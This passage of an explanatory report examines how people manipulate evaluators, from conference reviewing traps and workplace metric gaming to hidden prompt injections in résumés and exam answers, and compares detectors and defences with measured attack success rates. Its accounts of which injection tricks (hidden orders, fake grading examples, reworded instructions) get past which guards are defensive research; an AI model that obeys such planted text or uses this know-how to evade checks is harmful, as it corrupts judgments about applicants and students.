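Critics of these traps object to the distrust behind them. The machine learning researcher Ben Recht calls ICML's check a "sting operation" in Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), and complains that organisers assume everyone is cheating. Auer makes a similar complaint about NeurIPS: "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Shah answers that researchers gave the ICML check "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. Shah ran the check, so he is not a neutral judge of its popularity, but several people in the survey also praised it.

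An author who hides a demand for praise wants to change the verdict, while a telltale phrase inserted by a conference favours no paper and only shows how someone produced the review. Conferences can therefore insert such phrases and punish authors for hidden text without applying a double standard. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that a covert marker such as a made-up citation may be the most ethical defence against AI reviews. It quotes an author who had hidden a self-serving prompt and who said that neutral prompts also have to be sneaky, because a reviewer who notices one can easily get round it.

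This moral difference would also excuse an author who hid a neutral phrase. There is still a good reason to leave such traps to the organisers. An author could plant a common phrase and then use a chance match to discredit a harsh review. Organisers have no stake in any one paper, and they can draw the phrases at random and check the matches by hand.

Well-intentioned concealment can still do harm. Auer's first reaction shows that even neutral text can influence a verdict, by making a human reviewer suspect the authors. Reviewers received Atito's paper with text she had not written. Organisers could avoid much of this harm by announcing that they mark papers while keeping the phrases secret. An announcement would warn some offenders, but ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people.

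ICML's decision to reject the papers of reviewers it caught is harder to defend than its use of hidden instructions. The reviewers had agreed to the ban and knew what they risked, but the rejected papers also belonged to co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. The ban also made little measurable difference to acceptance decisions. Kim and colleagues report that ICML randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the conservative one and accepted 27.0 percent of them, compared with 26.5 percent of those it left under the permissive policy. This suggests that deleting the reviews and barring the reviewers would have been more proportionate than rejecting their co-authors' work. It doesn't show that fully machine-written reviews are harmless, because reviewers under both policies were supposed to judge the papers themselves.

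The method may not work for much longer. Recht expects that next year reviewers will look for the hidden text before uploading a paper, and some survey respondents called the trap "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Several respondents proposed that conferences instead give all reviewers an approved LLM and record its use, much as NeurIPS did in its experiment.

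## Employees measured by monitoring and scoring software

Software may score an employee on every call, parcel or hour of work, and sometimes displays the score on a screen in front of them. Employees therefore have many more chances to learn what raises their scores than researchers do, since a conference evaluates a paper once.

People often use "AI monitoring" to refer to several kinds of software. Activity counters log keystrokes, scanned items or minutes of inactivity, but they don't judge the work and don't need AI. Other software uses AI to rate conduct, such as how an agent handled a call or how a driver behaved on the road. Employers also use LLMs to draft performance reviews or to grade the material that goes into them. The best-documented cases of manipulation involve activity counters, so they aren't evidence about LLMs.

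### Simulated typing at Wells Fargo

In May 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth and investment management business. The bank's disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, referred to allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). A spokesperson said the bank did not tolerate unethical behaviour. City AM's *Bankers fired for ‘simulating’ being at their keyboards* (2024) reports that many of those dismissed had joined within the previous two years, but at least one had been there for more than seven.

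The disclosures do not identify the monitoring software. Software can count keystrokes without AI, so the case shows people gaming a measure of activity, but not necessarily an AI evaluator.

It also leaves open how much work these people were doing. Someone in wealth management may spend an hour on the phone to a client or reading a report, and a keyboard counter would wrongly record that hour as idle. Simulated typing would prevent that, but it would also make someone who was asleep appear active, and the employer couldn't tell the two apart from the count alone.

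### Inflated AI use at Amazon and Meta

By early 2026, some employers were measuring how much AI their staff used, usually in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. *Your AI Use Is a Performance Metric Now* (Rumage, 2026) reports that companies were increasingly making AI use part of performance reviews. Amazon wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

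In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running AI agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their AI usage totals, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Some employees then admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb a leaderboard. These accounts confirm that some employees did this, but not how many. The leaderboards only counted how much people used AI, and no AI judged their work.

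Amazon had told employees that their totals would not affect their performance reviews. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that several of them worried that managers were watching the totals anyway. They had some reason to worry, since Mediaweek reports that one of the employees who cheated did so after being told in a performance review that they were not using AI enough.

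Amazon shut down the leaderboard, called KiroRank, on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. The company said it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked about 85,000 workers. Their total for one 30-day period was more than 60 trillion tokens, an average of

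60 trillion ÷ 85,000 ≈ 706 million tokens each

A token is about three-quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), so this is some 530 million words per employee, far more than anyone could read in a month. The tokens were not necessarily wasted, because AI agents can process the same files many times while doing useful work. But an agent that fixes a serious fault may use as many tokens as one that keeps repeating the same failed steps.

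Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended high spending on tokens by saying that his best engineer used tokens worth as much as the engineer's salary and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if he is right, ranking employees by token use would not reliably identify such engineers once others started padding their totals.

When employees pad their token use, their employer pays for every extra token, whereas simulated typing costs it only the lost work. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026). How much of this was padding is unknown, since ordinary use was growing too. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' AI use.

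### When a short call stops meaning good service

Roytburg explains the leaderboards with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have to aim for it. Call centres had the same problem long before LLMs. An analyst at ISG Research (2010) describes a service centre for high-value customers that rewarded agents for keeping their average call below two minutes. Agents commonly hung up at two minutes, whether or not they had solved the customer's problem.

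This is one analyst's anecdote, but a hypothetical example shows how such a reward can make a once-useful measure unreliable. Suppose two agents each take ten calls. Eight are simple and last a minute and a half each, 12 minutes in total. The other two are difficult and take an expert three minutes each and a novice five.

| Agent | Total time | Calls | Average | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
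| Expert | 18 minutes | 10 | 1.8 minutes | 10 |
| Novice before the reward | 22 minutes | 10 | 2.2 minutes | 10 |
| Novice who hangs up at two minutes | 16 minutes | 10 | 1.6 minutes | 8 |
| Expert who also takes the two customers who ring back | 24 minutes | 12 | 2.0 minutes | 12 |

Before the reward is introduced, the average correctly ranks the expert above the novice, so a manager has good reason to trust it. Afterwards it ranks the novice higher, even though the novice solves fewer problems. If the two abandoned customers call back and reach the expert, finishing a colleague's work raises the expert's average to exactly two minutes, and the expert loses the reward.

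Short calls indicated skill only while agents had no reason to shorten them by other means. The theory of strategic classification describes the same effect in school admissions and lending.

Choosing another target may only replace one problem with another. Call Centre Helper's *7 Simple Tips for Designing Call Centre Agent Incentive Programmes* warns that rewarding agents for resolving a problem on the first call discourages them from asking for help. Clemens and Sauermann (2024), in *Making the Right Call*, studied a generous bonus scheme with performance thresholds and found no effect on average. Highly skilled workers did better under the scheme, but less skilled workers did not. Workers who can't reach a threshold through effort have the most to gain from manipulating their scores, though the study is not evidence that any did.

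### AI that scores the call itself

Software that evaluates what was said on a call could catch the novice who hangs up. An LLM reads the transcript and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer and acknowledged their concern. It can do this for every call, whereas human reviewers typically check fewer than 5 percent.

A call's score is only a proxy for good service. Contractor's *What AI Call Scoring Still Needs a Human to Hear* points out that a call can satisfy every item on a script and still leave the customer unsure. An agent can meet a requirement to acknowledge the customer's concern with one sympathetic sentence, then do nothing about it.

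In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar of Observe.AI, a call-centre software company, tested how much such scoring depends on things that should not matter. They took 3,000 transcripts of real calls, changed one feature at a time without changing the substance, and had 18 LLMs score both versions. On average, between 5.4 and 13 percent of verdicts flipped, depending on the model.

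Making the agent's expressions of empathy more intense flipped 7.85 percent of the verdicts. That figure includes changes in both directions, so agents can't conclude from it that effusive sympathy raises a score. Changing the agent's name and pronouns to suggest a different gender flipped 6.8 percent, so much of the effect of empathy may be general instability in the verdicts.

Information about an agent's past performance had a larger effect, flipping up to 16.4 percent of verdicts. Two agents could handle identical calls and get different scores because of their records. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

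There is much less evidence about how call-centre workers respond. Ameenah Salaam, of the Communications Workers of America, cites a survey of nearly 3,000 call-centre members that the union conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities. Majorities reported a wide variety of AI tools at work, including some for scheduling, training and evaluation. NABET-CWA reports that Jeanna Schow, a local officer of the union with 23 years' experience in the field, told US Senate staff that constant AI surveillance had made the job more stressful. Neither account shows whether agents now change what they say to get better scores from the software.

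Many employees may not know enough about the software to manipulate it. Virginia Doellgast, a professor of employment relations at Cornell, says in an article republished by Portside that workers often don't know what data the software collects or how employers use that data to evaluate them.

### How warehouse workers respond to their rates

Amazon warehouse workers have learned their monitoring system in much more detail. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying them through three online communities and interviews with 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 American states.

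Handheld scanners log each item and the time since the last one, and software uses this to calculate an hourly rate. Workers online described a standard of over 200 items an hour for new staff who collect goods from the shelves, and 420 in peak seasons, or one item every 8.6 seconds. Workers who fall short can face discipline or dismissal.

Interviewees gave many examples of faulty measurement. Scanners logged people out in the middle of a task, and a stopped conveyor belt counted against the person waiting for it. One worker said that a 15-minute break also counted as working time when the rate was calculated. At a standard of 200 items an hour, a worker who takes such a break during a four-hour stretch has to collect 800 items in three and three-quarter hours, or about 213 an hour.

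Some workers responded with what they called "tricks". Some tricks raised the recorded rate, others gained a few extra minutes of rest, and a few also saved pointless walking. Others got the worker easier tasks, which could leave the slower tasks to colleagues.

Managers could correct the records if they believed the worker's explanation, and interviewees thought that good relations with a manager helped. Managers are supposed to catch false records, but one interviewee said that they also edited the data to hide hours that would have made their own productivity figures look worse.

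Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", a term from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. In the factory Burawoy studied, workers made a game of beating their quotas, which relieved boredom but also raised the company's output. Cheon and Erickson likewise think most of the warehouse tricks serve management's interest in high rates. This seems true of tricks that save walking, but less true of tricks that only make the same work look faster.

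The study explains why workers manipulate the software, but it cannot show how common this is. The interviewees came from online communities where people exchange tips, and workers who never use tricks had less reason to discuss them.

Experiments have not supplied the missing evidence on gaming. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a field experiment on MTurk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants under AI and human management did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or future commitment, although in a survey people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes earlier experiments as contradictory and criticises many of them for using hypothetical scenarios, pretend AI or one-off tasks. One-off tasks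 are especially unsuitable for studying gaming because participants have no time to learn the scoring rule.

### Whether gaming is self-defence

Employers have good reasons to measure work. They pay for people's time, and colleagues often have to make up for someone who only pretends to be busy. Scoring everything can also be fairer than relying on a small sample. Reworked describes a company where managers used to spend a lot of time reviewing a portion of the customer support requests that employees had handled. The company now has AI score all of them every day. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's leaderboard created an unhealthy incentive but argued that most people won't try new tools without one.

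Workers can reply that the measures are often wrong and that they bear the consequences. Doellgast warns that mistakes by AI monitoring tools can lead to unfair pay cuts or dismissals. If a broken conveyor lowers a worker's rate and the manager refuses to adjust the figure, a trick that restores the rate makes the record more accurate, at least as a measure of the worker's effort.

This defence is convincing only when the trick offsets a real error. It does not excuse the agent who hangs up on a customer or the warehouse worker who leaves the slow tasks to others. Gaming can also make a bad measure last longer, because if everyone appears to meet an unreasonable target, managers have no reason to lower it and may raise it.

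Employees can challenge such measures more openly through collective bargaining. In an early 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members, about two-fifths reported that their contracts had provisions on automated management and surveillance, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Most workers, however, have no union contract.

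### Performance reviews and the missing evidence about LLMs

According to Reworked, companies such as JPMorganChase and SAP increasingly use AI in employee evaluations, for example to analyse data or develop improvement plans. An LLM that summarises a year's work for a manager may draw on text the employee wrote, which gives the employee a chance to influence the summary.

Employees already bend the truth for human readers. In a survey of 1,365 people by the résumé-writing company Kickresume, 71 percent admitted doing so in their self-reviews, and 72 percent suspected that their managers used AI to write performance reviews. The survey does not connect the two answers, so it is not evidence that people exaggerate because they expect an AI to read what they write.

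In a lawyer's hypothetical on Ohio Employer Law Blog, an employee hides instructions in a workplace complaint to influence how an AI describes the allegations. There appears to be no documented case of an employee manipulating an LLM evaluator this way, whether through a complaint, a self-review or a customer support record.

Employees may be more cautious than applicants, which would explain the lack of cases. An applicant who hides text in a résumé risks missing out on a job, while an employee risks losing their current one and can't easily deny having written their own self-review. But there may also be cases that nobody has looked for. Researchers could count hidden text in résumés because hireEZ gave them nearly 200,000 files, and conferences could search the papers they had received. Performance reviews and complaints are confidential, so employers would have to search them.

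## Detecting and neutralising hidden text

Detectors find hidden text by comparing what a page shows with what software extracts from it. Zhang and colleagues built two such detectors, and hireEZ now runs both in its products. An employer can also keep hidden text from affecting the score without deciding who cheated.

### Two detectors for résumés

The Hybrid Cascade Detector first applies fixed rules, without AI. For each piece of text in a PDF, it checks the font size, how much the text colour differs from the background, how much the brightness varies across that patch of the page, and how much of the patch has ink on it. The last two checks can catch text hidden in other ways, such as by transparency. About 98 percent of résumés pass all four checks and get no further checks.

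For the other 2 percent of résumés, an LLM reads only the suspicious excerpts. It decides whether each excerpt is an attempt to manipulate the screening or a formatting accident, and one manipulative excerpt is enough to flag the résumé. The detector also records where the excerpt is, so a person can find it.

The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer turns every page into an image, extracts the text from the same file, and gives both to an LLM that can process images. The LLM looks for words that are in the text but not in the image, and judges whether somebody hid them on purpose. It has no fixed rules, so it could catch a method of hiding text that nobody has written a rule for. But it has to process the whole document, and when the document is long, it sometimes misses hidden words or reports visible words as hidden.

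Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the newer of their two collections, using GPT-5. Both detectors returned valid results for only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés, mainly because the vision model timed out on long files. The researchers checked samples by hand and counted a flag as correct if the excerpt was in the file, a person could not easily see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

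| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cascade detector | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the vision detector | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The cascade detector flagged 793 résumés in all. If the samples are typical, the number of correct flags is

517 + (0.60 × 276) ≈ 683

which gives a precision of 86.1 percent. The vision detector was right about 558 of its 602 flags, or 92.7 percent. It was also much slower and more expensive, taking 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 per file, compared with 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 for the cascade detector. Checking all of the study's nearly 200,000 résumés would cost about $2,680 with the vision detector and $20 with the cascade detector.

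Recall is much less certain. Between them, the detectors found about 724 manipulated résumés. The cascade detector caught 94 percent of these and the vision detector 77 percent, but these percentages don't count manipulated résumés that both missed. If just 1 percent of the 61,151 unflagged résumés contained hidden text, the detectors would have missed another 612 cases, and the cascade detector's recall would fall to about 51 percent. The hand check of 100 files was too small to rule this out.

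An employer could run the cheap detector on every file and the vision detector only on the files the cheap one flags. For these 62,029 résumés, that would cost about $17 instead of $831. If the employer acted only when both detectors agreed, it would have had no false alarms among the 100 cases checked, but it would have missed about 29 percent of the manipulated résumés that at least one detector found.

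### Why general-purpose detectors fail

Programs that look for prompt injection in any kind of text did poorly on Zhang and colleagues' test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had been manipulated. PromptArmor, which asks an LLM whether a text contains an injection, found 7 of the manipulated files, and PromptGuard, a classifier trained on examples of attacks, found 5. Of the files flagged by DataSentinel, an LLM trained to react to inserted instructions, 0.9 percent were manipulated, slightly below the 1 percent expected from picking files at random.

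PromptArmor and PromptGuard did badly because they are designed to detect instructions, while most hidden text in real résumés is ordinary résumé content. Extracting the text removes its colour, so analysing the wording cannot distinguish a hidden list of skills from a visible one.

The test cannot show how much better hireEZ's own two detectors are than the other three, because both had already flagged all 100 of the manipulated résumés used. It is still good evidence that the other three are unsuitable for this task.

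Extracting text from a PDF can also make hidden instructions harder to detect. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden instruction. PromptGuard missed most of the instructions when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used information about how the PDF placed and drew the text correctly classified 95.9 percent of files in a balanced test.

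Detectors that used only information about a file's structure did poorly when they had to distinguish each manipulated file from a harmless one made from the same document. A detector that used only the words got a perfect score, but further checks showed that it relied on accidental clues in the artificial data. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their combined detector would work as well on real documents.

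### One flag in seven is wrong

About 110 of the cascade detector's 793 flags were false alarms, or one in seven. Yet the detector correctly cleared 99.8 percent of the honest résumés. The two figures are compatible because honest résumés are so much more common:

61,305 honest résumés × 0.18% ≈ 110 false alarms

A flag is less likely to be correct when manipulation is rarer. If only 0.1 percent of these applicants had hidden text, there would be 62 real cases. The detector would catch about 58 of them and raise about 110 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

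PhantomLint (Murray, 2025) is a program that first searches a document for phrases that resemble known commands to an LLM. It then takes an image of that part of the page, reads it with OCR, and checks whether the words are visible. On 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, it raised three flags. All three were wrong, though the false-alarm rate was only 0.09 percent.

PhantomLint also found the hidden command in all 113 real documents that Murray knew to contain one, including 65 CVs. This result probably overstates its recall, because Murray had found many of the documents by searching the web for phrases like the ones the program looks for. PhantomLint would miss a hidden list of skills, which does not resemble a command.

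In the hireEZ data, the cascade detector wrongly flagged decorative text that matched the background colour, scraps of watermarks left by file-conversion tools, and oddly formatted headers and footers as manipulation. Many of the vision detector's false alarms were visible text that the model had labelled as hidden.

These errors may not affect all applicants equally. Barach points out that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to an applicant. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms occurred because it had trouble reading letters outside the English alphabet, which suggests that names and qualifications from other countries could cause false alarms.

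If an employer had automatically rejected every flagged applicant in this collection, it would have turned away about 110 people who had hidden nothing. Some of the other 683 may not have known about the hidden text, since a template or a recruiter can add it. Barach recommends sending flagged documents to a person, with the evidence attached. Reviews can be quick when the detector shows the exact excerpt. At two minutes each, reviewing all 793 flags from more than 62,000 applications would take about 26 hours.

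### Scoring only what a person can see

Hidden text cannot raise a score if the scoring software never receives it. Before scoring, an employer can remove all text that is invisible on the page, including lists of skills and instructions to the AI. Nobody has to decide whether the applicant meant to cheat. A false alarm does little harm, because removing something like a scrap of watermark should not change the applicant's score.

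Mu and colleagues recommend this kind of cleaning as a first step, and advise employers to keep the original file so that someone can check what the program removed. The main risk is losing visible words. Replacing the extracted text with OCR output also introduces reading errors, like those that caused PhantomLint's false alarms.

Barach's open-source program ResumeShield keeps only the text that a web browser would display, turns disguised characters back into normal ones, and deletes phrases it recognises as orders to the evaluator. Finally, in a step Barach calls a fence, it puts the résumé between markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to judge, not as instructions.

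| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting recognised orders | 61.1% |
| Removing text a browser would not display | 33.3% |
| All three filters, without the fence | 16.7% |
| The fence alone | 0% |

Barach programmed the simulated screener to obey orders outside the fence and ignore those inside it, so the zero is not evidence about real LLMs. Barach acknowledges this and expects the fence to work only partly on a real model. The 104 documents were also short and artificial, and ResumeShield does not yet handle PDFs. The filter results are a little more informative. They show that removing undisplayed text stops many attacks, whatever their wording, and that reworded orders get past a filter that looks for known phrases.

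ResumeShield's detector missed 4 of the 72 manipulated documents, all with reworded instructions in plain view. Barach concludes that applicants can rephrase an instruction to get past a filter that checks wording, or leave it visible to get past one that looks for hidden text, but any recruiter who read a visible instruction to the screening software would recognise the manipulation.

That argument depends on a recruiter opening the file, which may not happen when hundreds of people apply. It also does not apply to hidden lists of skills, because an applicant who makes the list visible has an ordinary résumé with too many keywords, which is embarrassing only if the skills are false.

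### Warnings and guard models

Li and colleagues tested similar defences on real LLMs that grade student answers. In one defence, they added three warnings to the grader's instructions: one before the student's answer to treat everything between two markers as untrusted, one after the answer listing common tricks to disregard, and a final reminder to use only the official criteria.

The other defence was a guard model, a separate AI system that checks each answer for inserted instructions before the grader receives it. The table shows how often two kinds of inserted text raised the score despite either the warnings or PIGuard, one of the best guard models in the test.

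| Grader | Handwritten orders: warnings | Handwritten orders: PIGuard | Made-up grading examples: warnings | Made-up grading examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

Warnings needed almost no extra resources and changed the scores of normal answers by less than 1 percent, but they often gave little protection. Handwritten instructions raised Llama's scores every time without a warning and 95 percent of the time with one. PIGuard did better in every reported comparison, but the results favour it because Li and colleagues assumed that each answer it caught would get its original score back. In practice, a teacher would have to remove the inserted text or grade the answer by hand.

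The position of a warning may matter as much as its content. Li and colleagues measured how much weight Qwen3-4B gave to each sentence while producing a grade. The warning before the answer reduced the weight on an inserted instruction by 54.5 percent, while the two later warnings reduced it by about 28 and 32 percent. They attribute the difference to the early warning affecting how the model interprets the answer from the start. This was a case study of one small model, and less weight on an inserted instruction does not necessarily mean a fairer grade, but a teacher can put the warning first with no extra effort.

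Guard models can fail badly on unfamiliar tricks. In a test that included two leading guard models, OSS-Guard caught 96 percent of instructions written by people, but only 6.5 percent of texts refined by a second LLM and 3 percent of made-up grading examples. PIGuard caught 94, 88 and 78 percent respectively.

PIGuard did well on exam answers, while general-purpose detectors failed on résumés, because the text it had to find was more unusual. An honest exam answer rarely contains an order to the grader or a series of graded examples, but an honest résumé is full of skills, so added skills are harder to detect.

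The test of handwritten orders also contained far more manipulation than a normal class would. Half of its answers were manipulated, and PIGuard's precision, the share of flagged answers that were actually manipulated, was 99.6 percent. If only one answer in 100 were manipulated and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be roughly 70 percent, and a teacher who failed every flagged student would be wrong about three times in ten.

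### Defences that change honest people's results

A guard model blocks a suspicious answer, but a filter can try to repair it. In *SteadyEval*, Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM to delete inserted instructions and pass the rest to an unchanged grader. They tested it on 428 answers from university exams in machine learning and computer networking. Four kinds of inserted text raised grades by an average of 1.23 points on a 10-point scale without the filter, and lowered them by an average of 0.05 points with it.

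The near-zero average is misleading because large gains and losses cancelled each other out. Many manipulated answers still gained at least two points:

| Inserted text | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False grading rules | 53.9% | 27.0% |
| Hidden order | 44.2% | 31.1% |
| Direct order | 41.5% | 35.9% |
| Role-play request | 33.2% | 34.7% |

These results are disappointing for a filter trained on the same four kinds of text, with answers from the same two exams. Nobody knows how well it would work against a new trick.

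The filter also affected honest students. On unmanipulated machine learning answers, it reduced the average difference from human graders' scores from 2.81 to 2.25 points. On networking answers, it increased the difference from 2.59 to 3.27 points, and the grades were generally too low. Networking answers are often short and depend on exact terms, so deleting or rewording a few words can lower a student's grade. Anghel and colleagues also warn that the filter could harm non-native speakers and others whose phrasing happens to resemble an instruction. They suggest filtering only suspicious answers, checking what the filter removes, and calibrating the grades separately for each course.

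Defences can do even more harm in hiring. Mu and colleagues added an anti-cheating rule to a screening prompt, which cut the acceptance rate for honest applicants by about a quarter. They also trained a model to recognise instructions that did not belong in the material, which lowered honest applicants' acceptance rate from 46.2 to 35.9 percent. With both defences, the rate fell to 26.8 percent.

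| Manipulation | No defence | Rule | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented hidden experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| False job requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

The combined defence made every kind of manipulation less successful, but it also rejected about 42 percent of the honest applicants who would otherwise have passed. False notices about the job's requirements still worked 41 percent of the time. Because only about 1 percent of real résumés contain hidden text, an employer who adopted this defence would turn away far more honest applicants than cheats.

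The warnings that Li and colleagues tested hardly affected honest students. One possible reason is that most of the warnings told the grader to ignore inserted text, whereas the rule in the résumé test told the model to reject the person. A model instructed to look for cheats may judge everybody more harshly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the training also lowered the acceptance rate without telling the model to reject anyone. The models and tasks also differed. An employer should therefore test any new defence on ordinary applications first and count how many decisions change.

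### False claims in plain view

None of these methods can detect a false claim in visible text, such as an invented degree. Fencing off the applicant's text from the model's instructions doesn't help either, because the model is supposed to evaluate the claim. Somebody has to check the degree with the university or ask the applicant to demonstrate the claimed skill. These methods also let through applicants who adapt their visible text to the AI, which is mostly acceptable because they have hidden nothing.

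Human reviewers can catch problems that software misses, such as a top-ranked résumé with little relevant experience, but they are not a reliable standard either. The three human judges in the study by Mu and colleagues disagreed in 36 of the 61 cases about whether the candidate matched the job at all. Their agreement scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A reviewer is therefore more useful for answering a specific question, such as whether a suspicious excerpt is a watermark or a list of skills, than for giving a second general impression of the candidate.

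Flanagan (2026), in *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*, argues that employers should base the hiring decision on a structured interview, in which a trained interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and applies the same criteria. The interviewer would not follow an instruction hidden in a résumé. Flanagan writes for SocialTalent, which sells hiring training, and so has an interest in this conclusion. The reasoning is sound, but interviews do not help an honest applicant who lost a place on the shortlist to someone with a manipulated résumé. Employers therefore still need to remove hidden text from résumés before they draw up the shortlist.

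A work sample, in which the applicant does a small part of the job, tests the skill directly. Someone who hid "SQL" in a résumé but doesn't know the language will struggle to write a database query in front of an interviewer. The test is weaker if applicants do it at home, where an LLM can write the query for them. If an LLM also marks the work, applicants can hide instructions in it too, and the employer has to protect against that as well.

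## European and British duties on those who use AI to judge people

European and British law makes the companies that build AI evaluators and the organisations that use them bear most of the responsibility for them, not the people being judged. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the software and how organisations use it. Data protection law, which regulates decisions about individuals, matters more for now because the AI Act's main rules on evaluators do not apply until December 2027.

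### Which evaluators are high-risk

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists these systems, including AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or monitors and evaluates workers. In education, the list includes AI that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned, or detects prohibited behaviour during tests.

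These uses are on the list because they can greatly affect people's lives. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, such systems can affect workers' career prospects, livelihoods and rights. In education, according to Recital 56, a mark or an admission decision may determine the course of someone's career. The European Commission's *Employment* page adds that AI used in hiring and evaluation may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

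Annex III does not mention peer review, so a journal that uses an AI reviewer does not have these duties. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably does not cover a keystroke counter or a grader that only looks for words on a fixed list, although both are easy to game.

A system on the high-risk list can still be exempt if it only does a narrow or preparatory task. In the Commission's examples, software that organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt, but software that ranks them is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking. The law firm McCann FitzGerald warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that adding a person to the process does not by itself change the classification. A tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs is outside the high-risk category because employers have no control over it.

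The European Commission's examples do not include a detector of hidden text. The closest example is a background check that raises alerts about applicants, which employers can use to exclude people before anyone reads their files. The Commission treats this system as high-risk, with no exemption, because it profiles people. A detector that labels applicants as cheats looks similar, since it assesses their reliability. The case for calling the task narrow is stronger for a program that removes hidden text from every file without labelling anyone a cheat.

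These examples appear to come from draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

### What the builder owes and what the deployer owes

The Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone using an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, according to the definition quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. British and American companies may also have duties under the Act if they use AI to assess candidates based in the EU, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on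 High-Risk AI*.

| Duty | Builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to manipulation (Article 15) | Design the system to withstand it | Follow the builder's instructions |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Make it possible to understand, question and override results | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Input data (Article 26) | – | Ensure that data under its control is relevant and representative |
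| Monitoring (Article 26) | Collect and analyse reports of problems | Watch how the system performs, report serious risks and suspend use |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Notice (Article 26) | – | Tell workers and their representatives beforehand, and tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them |
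| Explanation (Article 86) | – | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Deployers often underestimate their own duties. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who prepares companies for the Act describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". The vendor can build a tool that lets recruiters override a score, but only the employer can give them the time and authority to do so.

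An employer can also take on the builder's duties, for example when its human resources department writes a prompt that makes a general-purpose chatbot rank CVs. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over these duties, including the duty to make the system resist manipulation. The company that supplied the chatbot must then share what it knows about the system's limitations and failures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, waives this duty to share if the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer who ignores such a restriction could have to defend against prompt injection without the supplier's help.

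### How much manipulation a system must withstand

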